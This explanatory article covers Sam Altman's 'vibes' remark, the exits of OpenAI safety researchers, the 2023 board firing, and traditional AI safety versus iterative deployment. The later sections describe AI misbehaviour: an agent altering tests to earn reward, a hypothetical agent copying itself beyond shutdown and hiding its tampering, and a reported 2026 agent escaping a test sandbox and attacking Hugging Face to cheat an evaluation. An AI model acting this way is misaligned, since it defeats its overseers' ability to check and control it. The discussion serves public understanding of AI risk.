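# Sam Altman's "vibes" remark and the departures of OpenAI's safety researchers

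## OpenAI and its safety researchers before the interview

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Sam Altman is its chief executive. In April 2026 The New Yorker quoted Altman as saying that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety, and some coverage took the remark to explain why the company's safety researchers had left. How much it explains their departures depends partly on what they had come to OpenAI to do and on what had already happened between Altman and the people whose job was to oversee him.

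### From laboratory to company

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In the founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, with no need to earn a financial return. Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs, the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever directed research, and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer. Donors committed $1 billion. The founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how much good human-level AI could do, or how much damage it could cause if built or used incorrectly.

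How much of OpenAI's mission was about safety depends on the wording, which has changed. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted OpenAI's website as saying that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely." The announcement on OpenAI's site today has the same sentence without the word "safely." OpenAI made firmer commitments in its 2018 charter. It defined its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." It promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe. It also promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help, typically once that project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

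*OpenAI #16*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the New Yorker article at length. According to one extract, Altman assured the first people who joined OpenAI that it would always be a nonprofit and nothing else, and programmers took large pay cuts to join on those terms.

In a history of its structure, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had come to expect AGI to cost about $10 billion, mostly for staff and compute (the computing power used to train, run and study AI models), but donors had given $137 million in cash. So in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, in which investors and employees could earn profits up to a cap. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. To raise more, the company had to show that it could earn revenue before reaching AGI, and in 2020 it built its first product. ChatGPT followed in 2022, and by the end of 2024 more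 than 300 million people were using it each week.

The current arrangement dates from October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business, Microsoft owns roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors own the remaining 47%. Profits are no longer capped. The Foundation still appoints every director of the business and can replace any of them, and a Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees safety practices across the organisation.

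Critics see these changes as a gradual abandonment of OpenAI's safety mission. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026), Gioino cites the company's tax filings as evidence. The forms for 2022 and 2023 describe AI that "safely benefits humanity," but the form for 2024 omits "safely." Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, argues that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither organisation's mission mentions it. He seems right about accountability, but the omission is weaker evidence that OpenAI's attitude to safety changed. The new sentence is nearly word for word the one in the 2018 charter, written when nobody doubted that OpenAI employed people to work on the risks of AGI.

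In Altman's view, OpenAI's odd structure protects safety. In September 2026 he ruled out a stock market listing that year, as Ma reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026), calling it an "ill-advised moment" given everything happening with safety. He said that OpenAI had put up with its complicated governance so that it could make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. Musk, who left in 2018, sued over the alleged betrayal of the nonprofit mission and lost in May 2026. According to Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, the jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had stayed true to its founding purpose.

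### What counts as safety work

In April 2018 Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, testified to a committee of Congress that AI safety was essentially the study of how to keep increasingly powerful systems predictable and interpretable (Clark, 2018). OpenAI had no products then. Once it had customers, "safety" came to cover at least five kinds of work, done by different people for different reasons. Much of the argument about who left and why comes from failing to distinguish between them.

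Product safeguards protect people from the systems now on sale. For example, if a user tells ChatGPT that they are thinking of suicide, safeguards are meant to make it point them towards help and refuse to discuss methods. They include training, filtering, and rules about who may use which systems. OpenAI says that releasing its first product taught it how different real-world safety was from what it had expected in the laboratory.

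Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what harm a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted badly on its own. Testers might check whether a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen or break into a computer network without help. These tests improve safety only if somebody acts on the results, for instance by delaying a release or adding a safeguard.

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. An OpenAI employee on the alignment team, who posts as roon, gave examples of this work in an exchange that thezvi reproduces: looking for deceptive behaviour in models, getting models to confess to it, and supervising the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before answering. If a model writes in its reasoning that it will fake a test result, a monitor can catch the plan before anyone relies on the answer.

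Existential safety is work to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Altman wrote in 2015 that a superhuman AI would more probably wipe people out through indifference, while pursuing some other goal, than through malice. Much alignment research serves existential safety, and OpenAI set up its superalignment team in July 2023 to align AI smarter than people. But research that makes a chatbot follow instructions better may not help control a system that can outwit its overseers, and some existential safety measures involve no laboratory work. One example is the charter's promise to stop competing with a project that is ahead, which is meant to prevent a race in which nobody has time for precautions.

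Preparing society for advanced AI means changing the world around the technology. In April 2026 OpenAI published proposals for a public wealth fund, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and plans for containing dangerous systems after their release. The public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) issued in June lists "resilience" among its five principles, and in *Our principles* the company says it can imagine periods when it would have to trade some of the empowerment AI brings people for more resilience. thezvi called the April proposals a publicity stunt that treats superintelligence as a problem of jobs and redistribution. Even on a kinder reading, a wealth fund and a method for controlling a superhuman system address different problems, and a company could make great progress on one without making any on the other.

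A company has different incentives for product safeguards and existential safety research. When a product safeguard fails, a customer is hurt, newspapers write about it and somebody may sue. Gioino notes that plaintiffs have already sued OpenAI and Altman for negligence and wrongful death. Existential safety research deals with systems that mostly don't exist yet, its benefits go to everybody including the company's rivals, and no customer pays extra for it. It may also need a great deal of compute that could otherwise run ChatGPT. So an executive under commercial pressure could easily spend more on safeguards every year while letting existential safety research shrink, without ever deciding to oppose safety.

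Suppose a company has 100 people working on safety, 80 on product safeguards and 20 on existential safety. It disbands the existential safety group, all 20 members leave, and it hires 60 more people for safeguards. Its safety staff has grown by 40%, but nobody works on existential safety anymore. The chief executive can truthfully say that the company has never invested more in safety, even if a researcher who resigned is also right that it has abandoned the work that mattered.

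People disagree about how to classify OpenAI's alignment work. When the New Yorker article revived complaints about the company's dissolved teams, roon answered that the alignment team was one of the largest and most compute-rich research programmes at OpenAI, and that dissolving a team usually has more to do with people than with functions. On this account, the work continues under another name. thezvi accepted that the work was real and worth doing, but called it mostly "mundane alignment," meaning improvements to present and near-future systems in the hope that they will carry over to much more powerful ones. Neither denies that OpenAI has an alignment team, but they disagree about whether its work could ever keep a superintelligent system under control, which can't be judged from the team's size.

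### The board dismisses Altman, and he returns

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board," and that this had hindered the board in its responsibilities. The board then consisted of Sutskever, the Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The board could fire him because the nonprofit controlled the company. The three outside directors held no shares in the company, and its investors had no vote.

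Altman's dismissal did not last. Brockman, who lost the chairmanship in the same announcement, quit that day. SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed a report that three senior researchers were leaving too, including Aleksander Madry, who headed a team that evaluated potential risks from AI. The timing suggests a protest against the board, which would mean that OpenAI's safety staff were not united against Altman. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* attributes his restoration to a staff revolt and to pressure from powerful backers, including Microsoft. OpenAI dates the decision to rehire him to 21 November, four days after the dismissal. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

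A committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, it found that the old board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but in haste, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal."

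Witnesses in Musk's lawsuit gave largely consistent accounts of distrust in Altman. Toner described a pattern of behaviour with no single cause, relating to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight," as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a 2023 memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had been considering his concerns for about a year by then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He also testified that he later signed the letter calling for Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman rejected the whole portrayal and told the court that he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

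Safety was still a factor in the board's decision to fire Altman. A board that is supposed to keep AGI development safe learns most of what it knows from the chief executive. The New Yorker reported, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that Altman briefed the board for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review, and that McCauley heard about it from an employee on the way out of the meeting. According to the same article, Sutskever concluded that Altman's alleged conduct did not create an environment fit for building a safe AGI. Directors who believed that could have acted out of concern for safety without objecting to any particular product, if they doubted that they would hear about the next problem.

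OpenAI published a summary of the WilmerHale review but no full report, and many current and former employees told The New Yorker that they were shocked by how little the company disclosed. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his reinstatement had received an oral briefing on the findings. An unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter called that an outright lie.

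### The New Yorker investigation

The article that renewed attention to these events, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", appeared in early April 2026. Ronan Farrow, an investigative reporter, and Andrew Marantz, a staff writer at the magazine, wrote it. It is about 16,000 words long, according to the count given with *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026), a podcast about the article that they recorded with Klonick. Farrow said that he had worked on the story for a year and a half, and that he and Marantz had interviewed more than 100 people and obtained over 200 pages of documents.

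Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker investigation relies heavily on material that Sutskever compiled for the board from Slack messages and personnel documents, and on private notes that Dario Amodei kept over several years at OpenAI before leaving with colleagues to found the rival company Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the result as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations." Tom’s Guide's *‘Almost a sociopathic lack of concern’* points out that no single document is decisive. Some people who have worked with Altman defend him strongly, crediting him with OpenAI's growth and with the speed that its market demands. Altman disputes several of the episodes and says that he does not remember others.

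More than 100 interviews and many documents written at the time are substantial evidence of how some colleagues saw Altman. But these are still colleagues' accounts, and two of the most important witnesses now run companies that compete with OpenAI. The extracts in circulation also need care, because thezvi, who quotes the article at greatest length, admitted leaving out the accusations that were unconvincing. thezvi judged the article mostly fair but inclined to make things look suspicious.

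Farrow and Marantz's article is mostly about whether Altman tells the truth and keeps promises. A researcher could leave because they distrusted him, even if they shared all his opinions about AI. His remark about "vibes" applies only to researchers who left because they thought his approach to the technology was wrong, which they could think while trusting him completely.

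## What Altman said and how it became an explanation

Outlets quote Altman's remark differently. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes him as saying, "My vibes don't really fit with a lot of this traditional A.I ..." The longer extract that thezvi reproduces has "My vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff." Tech Brew, a technology newsletter that covered the article the day it appeared, also uses "match."

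Nobody has explained the difference. The New Yorker may have revised the sentence, or The Decoder may have misquoted it. "Match" is more likely the word the magazine first published, since two outlets have it, one of them writing the same day.

The difference between the two versions matters little. The word "this" in The Decoder's version could refer to something the reporters had just mentioned, which makes the remark sound slightly more like a reply, but one word is weak evidence. In both versions Altman speaks of "a lot of" traditional AI safety, which leaves him free to accept the rest. He doesn't define "traditional AI safety," which usually means the school of thought, older than today's chatbots, that treats loss of control over very capable AI as the central danger.

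### The passage around the remark

thezvi leads into the quotation with a list of things OpenAI had given up. It had dissolved its superalignment team and another team that worked on readiness for AGI, and it had stopped naming safety among its "most significant activities" on a tax form. The list is in thezvi's own words, so it gives a rough idea of what comes before the remark in the article, though not of how closely the two are connected.

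After the remark, Altman insisted that he still prioritised safety. Farrow and Marantz pressed him for specifics and found him vague: "We still will run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects."

The reporters also asked to interview OpenAI researchers working on existential safety. A company representative, who struck them as confused, asked what they meant by the term and said it was "not, like, a thing."

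Some readers suspected a trick question, which Marantz denied on the podcast *Offline* (transcript in StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies*, 2026). He said that he and Farrow had asked the question "multiple ways, multiple times," because "safety" can also mean ordinary product safeguards. He added that he hadn't invented the fear that AI might kill everyone, and that OpenAI had told him to be afraid of it.

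thezvi had some sympathy for the representative, because "existential safety" isn't a standard term, but thought the representative should still have known what it meant. He has a point. When OpenAI announced the superalignment team in 2023, it warned that AGI might lead to human extinction if nobody solved alignment.

Even so, the representative's answer is poor evidence about OpenAI's research. Spokespeople for large companies often don't know what the researchers are doing, and OpenAI's staff say that alignment work continues. The answer is better evidence of how the company had come to talk about itself. Speaking to reporters in 2026, its representative either didn't recognise or didn't want to discuss a danger that the company had publicly warned about three years earlier.

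### The missing question

The Decoder's headline ends "and it's just Sam Altman's vibes." The outlet writes in its first sentence that in the New Yorker profile Altman "explains why so many safety researchers have left OpenAI." It then gives the remark and adds that Anthropic's founders were former OpenAI safety researchers who left "over exactly these concerns." The Decoder itself connected the remark to the departures, and it doesn't quote Altman saying anything about the people who left.

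Other writers used the same sentence differently. Tech Brew included it in a paragraph about weakened safeguards, alongside the charter's promise to help a rival that was closer to AGI and the board that once had the independence to fire Altman. thezvi used it as an example of how easy Altman makes things for his critics. Neither treated it as a reason for anyone's resignation.

None of the three outlets reports what question Altman was answering. If Farrow or Marantz had asked why so many safety researchers had quit, the remark would be his explanation of the departures, and The Decoder would be right. If they had asked whether he still worried about human extinction, it would describe his own attitude, and we'd learn nothing directly about why anyone else resigned. The reporters discussed Altman's changing views at length on the New Yorker Radio Hour, but according to the transcript in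 WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they didn't bring up the remark or what had prompted it.

In the sentences that follow, Altman insisted that he still prioritised safety. That is a more natural reply to someone who has suggested otherwise than to someone who has asked why employees quit, so the question was probably about OpenAI's commitment to safety. This is only a guess, because Farrow says that he and Marantz spoke to Altman more than a dozen times, and magazine writers often place sentences from different conversations next to each other.

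### Three readings of the remark

Readers could take the remark as a cause of the departures, as a rejection of one school of thought, or as an admission that safety had become a lower priority. All three could be true at once, but Altman's words support some much better than others.

The remark gives least support to the "vibes explanation", the claim that safety researchers left OpenAI because their outlook did not fit with Altman's. That explanation also assumes that the people who left belonged to the traditional school, and that they left because of the mismatch rather than, for example, a broken promise or a better offer elsewhere. Neither assumption is far-fetched. Someone who thinks that uncontrolled AI might kill everyone will probably not enjoy working for a chief executive who dislikes that way of thinking.

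But Altman described his vibes in the present tense in an article published in 2026, after the departures that the remark is used to explain. Anthropic's founders left in 2020, and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Sutskever, left in 2024. Marantz said on the Radio Hour that, according to many people, Altman had recruited OpenAI's early researchers by telling them he was as scared as they were. If that's right, either Altman's outlook changed after they joined or he had misled them about it. A researcher who came to believe that Altman had misled them would have a much more serious reason to leave than a difference in outlook.

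The words fit a rejection of one school of thought much better. "Traditional" refers to a particular way of thinking about safety, and Altman distances himself somewhat from it. But "vibes" is a strange word for an intellectual disagreement, because it suggests taste or temperament. Someone who thinks a theory is false can usually name the part that is wrong. Altman could have said, for example, that powerful AI will be easier to control than the early theorists expected. He might put the risk of disaster about as high as a traditional safety researcher does and simply dislike the gloom. So the remark is good evidence that he didn't feel at home in the tradition, but it doesn't show which of its claims he rejected.

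Altman explicitly denied that safety had become a lower priority, but he weakened the denial by promising safety projects and then, in the same sentence, retreating to projects that are merely near safety. Charitably, he could have been taking care with labels. Monitoring a model's written reasoning, for example, helps with current products as well as future ones, and a traditionalist might not call it safety research at all. But the reporters had asked for specifics, and Altman didn't name a single project in the published exchange, which supports a less charitable reading.

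The less charitable interpretation seems more natural, but it's still weak evidence that OpenAI was doing less on safety, because executives give vague answers even about projects they fund generously. To judge whether safety became a lower priority, it would be better to look at staff, compute and delayed releases than at a few words from an interview.

### What Altman had said before about people leaving

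Altman had spoken publicly about departing safety staff before, and his earlier answers are in some ways more informative than the remark.

Leike resigned in May 2024 and said OpenAI was not devoting enough resources to preparing for AI that could be smarter than people. Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* (2024) reproduces Altman's reply. Altman thanked Leike for his contributions to alignment research and to OpenAI's "safety culture," said he was very sad to see him go, and conceded Leike's main complaint, saying "He's right we have a lot more to do." He said OpenAI was committed to doing it and promised a longer post.

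Altman and Brockman issued that post jointly. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, they committed OpenAI to a "very tight feedback loop," rigorous testing, world-class security, more safety research aimed at different timescales, and collaboration with governments. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* called the statement lengthy but ultimately vague.

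Altman's reply to Leike shows no clash of outlook. If Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do, then by his own account the two men wanted the same thing, and Leike left because he didn't think the company was doing it. Anyone who takes the 2026 remark at face value as an explanation of Leike's departure has to explain why Altman responded so differently at the time. He may have been being polite, as people are when a senior colleague resigns in public, and contradicting Leike would have made a bad week worse.

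In April 2025, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked Altman on stage at the TED conference how many people had left his safety team and why. According to the transcript published by The Singju Post, Altman replied that he didn't know the exact number but that there were "clearly different views about AI safety systems." He then said that roughly a tenth of the world was using OpenAI's systems and that he was very proud of their safety record.

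Anderson objected that a good record isn't really the issue when the technology is becoming exponentially more powerful. Handling weaker systems safely doesn't show that someone can handle much more powerful ones. Altman agreed that the stakes would rise and said that you have to care about safety all the way along. But he argued that the way to learn how to build safe systems is to release them step by step and get feedback "while the stakes are relatively low." This practice, called iterative deployment, includes correcting the faults that appear in use.

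So Altman had given something close to the vibes explanation a year before The Decoder announced that the departures had "finally" received one. The TED answer is better evidence for that explanation because we know what he was asked. It also has more content, since he said that people held different views about safety and, a minute later, described a method that some of them might reject.

It's still not very strong evidence. "Different views" is the explanation almost any chief executive would prefer, since nobody has to be at fault. It also leaves out Leike's complaint about resources. And Altman didn't name anyone at TED, so there's no way to tell which departures he meant, or whether he meant particular ones at all.

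Altman told Anderson that his thinking about where the big risks lay had evolved, but he still included the traditional worry that models could improve themselves until people lost control. This fits the "a lot of" in his later remark, since a person can dislike much of a tradition and still accept that its central danger is real.

### Reactions and later comments

Critics mostly attacked Altman's reassurances and the representative's answer, and said less about the "vibes" remark. In a response that thezvi reproduces, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about extinction from AI, addressed the policy proposals that OpenAI published that same week. He was glad that OpenAI acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI systems. But he said that a company gambling with civilisation doesn't meet its duties by telling reporters that it is very concerned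 and "vaguely working on it," especially when an employee insists that the subject isn't a thing. He wanted OpenAI to say outright that the technology is horribly dangerous and that it would prefer the whole world to go much slower.

thezvi took the passage as part of a longer change in how Altman talks about risk, playing dangers up when that was useful to him and down when it wasn't. OpenAI relied from the start on employees who thought it an especially noble place to work, and talk of danger helped to attract them. thezvi wasn't sure that this was the whole story, and thought that Altman had probably stayed candid about the risks for longer than was good for business.

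Marantz was harsher on the Radio Hour, where he contrasted Altman's early warnings with his later optimism and said that "either you were lying then or you're lying now." The host, David Remnick, suggested that research might have made Altman less alarmed. Marantz replied that Altman could have argued this but hadn't. According to WNYC Studios' transcript, he said Altman had instead redefined the alignment problem from a threat to civilisation to an annoyance, like Instagram algorithms that tempt people to waste time.

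People can change their minds without lying before or after, even if they explain the change badly, and Marantz's dilemma overlooks this. Altman defended himself, in remarks quoted by The Decoder, by saying that some people want a leader who is absolutely sure and never changes, while AI is a field where "things change extremely quickly." Farrow, Marantz's co-author, was closer to this view than Marantz was. He told Remnick that he didn't come away thinking of Altman as a villain, and that Altman often believes what he is saying in the moment.

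Farrow also said that Altman tends to tell people what they want to hear. If so, what he says in an interview may not be his settled opinion. But the "vibes" remark is a bit more credible than most, because he was talking to two reporters who were investigating whether he had abandoned his safety commitments, and saying that safety wasn't his vibe would not have charmed them.

Altman doesn't seem to have explained the remark since, though he has said more about safety. In September 2026 he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Weeks later he told Politico that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm from it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*.

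Altman's remark sounds less cavalier in the fuller summary in *Sam Altman专访* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu. He said that society should tolerate limited harms that it understands in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it, but should never accept a risk of catastrophe. He said AI could go wrong if people lost control of it or if somebody gathered too much power in the name of safety. He placed OpenAI in a pragmatic middle between these two dangers, and accused Anthropic of leaning towards a world in which a single laboratory controls the technology and hands out the benefits from above.

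That is a competitor's description of Anthropic, and it flatters OpenAI, but it is a much clearer statement of disagreement than anything Altman said about vibes. As of October 2026, he still named loss of control, the traditional school's central fear, as one of the two great dangers. He disagreed about how much power anyone should hold in order to prevent it.

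## What "traditional AI safety" means and where Altman disagrees with it

"Traditional AI safety" is a loose label for a school of thought whose members disagree about a great deal. Most of them think that very capable AI may pursue goals its makers didn't intend, that people may be unable to undo such a failure, and that researchers should therefore solve the problem before anyone builds the systems. Altman has accepted a version of the danger since before he helped found OpenAI. He mainly disagrees that the solution has to come first.

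### What the school believes

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, gave the school its best-known illustration in 2003. He imagined a superintelligent machine whose main goal was to make paperclips. It would turn the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the point more bluntly in a 2008 book chapter. He wrote that the AI wouldn't hate people or love them, but they are made of atoms it could use for something else.

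In these stories, the makers get the machine's goal slightly wrong, and the machine, though not evil, is extremely good at achieving it. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off, so the machine could end up in conflict with people while pursuing something that sounds harmless.

Engineers usually learn from accidents. When a bridge falls down, investigators find out why, and the next bridge is better. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that this might not work for an AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task, because such a system, if it had the wrong goals, would stop people from changing them or replacing it.

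Bostrom opened that book with a fable in which some sparrows decide to raise an owl to help them build nests. Only one asks whether they should learn to tame owls first, and most of the flock flies off to look for an egg. According to The Independent's *What is superintelligence?*, Bostrom left the story unfinished because he thinks humanity is still looking for the egg. Yudkowsky had similarly argued in 2008 that safety isn't a part engineers can invent at the last minute and bolt on to a finished design.

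The school grew, and the *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction based loosely on Bostrom's work, lists Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell among the people who shared its concern.

Someone can believe that advanced AI is dangerous without believing that the safety problem has to be solved before it is built. The second belief also depends on thinking that researchers can solve the problem without having the dangerous systems to study, and that they wouldn't learn enough from building weaker ones. Both assumptions are debatable, the first because it's hard to work out how to control a kind of system no one has seen.

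### What the laboratories adopted

AI laboratories accepted the school's account of the problem more than its proposed solution. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an attempt to restate the school's worries as problems that researchers could study in ordinary machine-learning systems. In one example, a cleaning robot that earns a reward for seeing no mess might cover the mess up. This is a version of the paperclip problem small enough to experiment with.

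By 2023 OpenAI was aligning its chatbots largely by asking people to judge their answers and training the models to give the kind people preferred. When it announced the superalignment team that July, it admitted that its current methods would not work for superintelligence, because people couldn't reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. This admission is close to Bostrom's view, and MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025) quotes it.

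Instead of waiting, OpenAI planned to build more capable systems and use them to help align their successors. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company believes that greater intelligence can help align superintelligence, though this is "not yet proven."

The MIRI response calls this a dangerous plan. Nobody knows how to make an AI that will reliably try to solve the alignment problem, because that problem is itself unsolved. An AI clever enough to solve it might also be clever enough to cause a catastrophe. If those two levels of ability are far apart, OpenAI could stop safely between them, but nobody knows whether they are.

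Because of this history, people use the word "alignment" to mean different things, as in the dispute over "mundane alignment." The philosopher Joe Carlsmith begins his series of essays on alignment by restricting himself to a version of the problem that concerns full-blown superintelligences.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's rival method is iterative deployment. In February 2023 the company wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it wanted to release successively more powerful systems and learn from operating them in the real world. It thought a gradual transition would give people and governments time to understand the technology and regulate it. Altman had already written in April 2022, when OpenAI showed its image generator DALL·E 2 to a limited group, that "in general, we are believers in incremental deployment strategies."

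The best argument for the method is that real use reveals faults nobody would have thought of. Altman gave an example in an October 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). When some people asked ChatGPT to play a role or pretend to write a book, it encouraged them in delusional thoughts. Nearly all adults could handle this kind of fiction, but a tiny share could not. A theorist who had spent the previous decade on the paperclip thought experiment would probably not have predicted this problem. Altman called it "one of these things that you learn as you go," and OpenAI added restrictions.

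The lesson came from harm to the people who became deluded. Iterative deployment always involves some harm to users, so its supporters have to argue that finding the fault later, in a more powerful system, would have been worse.

OpenAI defends the method with a prediction about how AI will develop. According to its safety page, it used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden jump, but it now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is continuous, the best way to make the next system safe is to study the current one, whereas before a sudden jump a company could only rehearse, because it could learn little from today's systems about what comes after. OpenAI says people in the field saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback or a learning opportunity for AGI safety, depending on which kind of progress they expected.

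OpenAI's example of its older thinking was its decision to initially withhold GPT-2, a 2019 language model, over fears of malicious use. In one version of the page, which thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company called that level of caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. The page now has "outsized" instead.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, disputed this history. According to Fortune (2025), he said that OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. If he's right, caution and gradual release are compatible, and OpenAI was wrong to treat caution as belonging to a time before it discovered gradual release.

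The usual objection to iterative deployment is that it fails when the first serious error is irreversible. OpenAI partly concedes this, saying that the risks of some future model may be unacceptable even given its benefits. It might then test the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only the tools that the model had developed. These precautions still depend on someone recognising that the model is dangerous before it does the damage.

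The MIRI response also points out that "continuous" doesn't mean slow. In forecasting, progress is continuous if it follows the trend predicted from past data, and that trend can be very steep. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ more from today's world than today's does from the world of the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years. People could predict a change that fast and still have no time to correct their mistakes.

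### One fault under both methods

Suppose a company trains an AI agent to repair software and rewards it whenever a program passes its tests. The agent usually repairs the program, but in about one job in 1,000 it alters the tests instead, because that earns the reward too.

A company that believes in iterative deployment might start with 200 jobs in the laboratory. If each job independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, the company has an 82% chance of seeing no failures (0.999^200 ≈ 0.82). It then lets a few hundred employees use the agent under supervision. They run 10,000 jobs, about ten go wrong, and somebody notices. The company pauses access, restores the damaged files, turns the failures into new tests and retrains the agent before any customer sees it. This causes a week of minor disruption, but the company finds a fault it didn't know to look for.

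Traditional safety researchers would notice that the company wants working software but rewards the agent for passing tests, and they would expect a capable agent to exploit the difference. They would then ask what the same agent might do with much greater abilities, such as behaving well only when it could tell that somebody was watching. Before training a system that could do serious damage, they would want a reliable way to give it the right goal or to detect the wrong one. They might predict the fault before any accident happened, but they might also work for years without finding a solution, and they would probably miss faults that depend on how customers behave.

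If, in one job in 1,000, a far more capable agent copied itself on to computers where nobody could shut it down, the same 10,000 supervised jobs would again be expected to produce about ten failures. But the company couldn't learn from all ten if it didn't survive the first. Its repairs to weaker agents may already have removed the fault, or they may only have taught the agent to hide its tampering, in which case its safety record would look best just before the disaster.

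Which method is better depends mostly on whether harmless warnings come before dangerous failures, and whether fixes that work on weak systems still work on strong ones. Iterative deployment is clearly better if both are true, but could be fatal if either is false.

Events at OpenAI in 2026 gave both sides some evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The company took this as support for iterative deployment, and it was, because the warning came early and the company acted on it.

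That same month, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group said that the models were still trying to complete a task people had set, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. Iterative deployment relies on early failures being recoverable, and this one was. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky warned about agents that pursue an assigned goal by means nobody wanted, as this agent did. The agent also escaped during a test, so a more gradual public release wouldn't have helped.

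### What Altman has said since 2015

In two blog posts in early 2015, Altman sounded like a member of the school. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity," recommended Bostrom's book and thanked Amodei for reading his drafts. He wanted governments to regulate the technology. One safeguard he suggested was to allow development beyond a certain point only on computers cut off from all networks. In a passage that the MIRI response quotes, however, he doubted that such measures would stop anything except accidental errors. He also thought the necessary safety research should start immediately, and that it was "almost entirely separate" from the work then being done to make AI more capable.

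By December, Altman's emphasis had already shifted. An interviewer asked whether OpenAI might empower a villain by sharing its technology. Altman answered that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor, and that this was safer than having one AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) replied that Altman and Musk were discussing who would "use" a superhuman intelligence as if it were a microwave. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it doesn't matter much who owns it, and having many of them could mean many chances for something to go wrong. Altman's answer shows that he disagreed with parts of traditional AI safety as early as OpenAI's first month. He may still have worried about control, since the question was about villains.

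Altman used almost the same label in January 2023. He told the journalist Connie Loizos that "traditional AI safety thinkers" reveal more about themselves than they mean to when they describe what AGI will be like. He had therefore been distancing himself from the school by name for at least three years before The New Yorker quoted him on his vibes in 2026.

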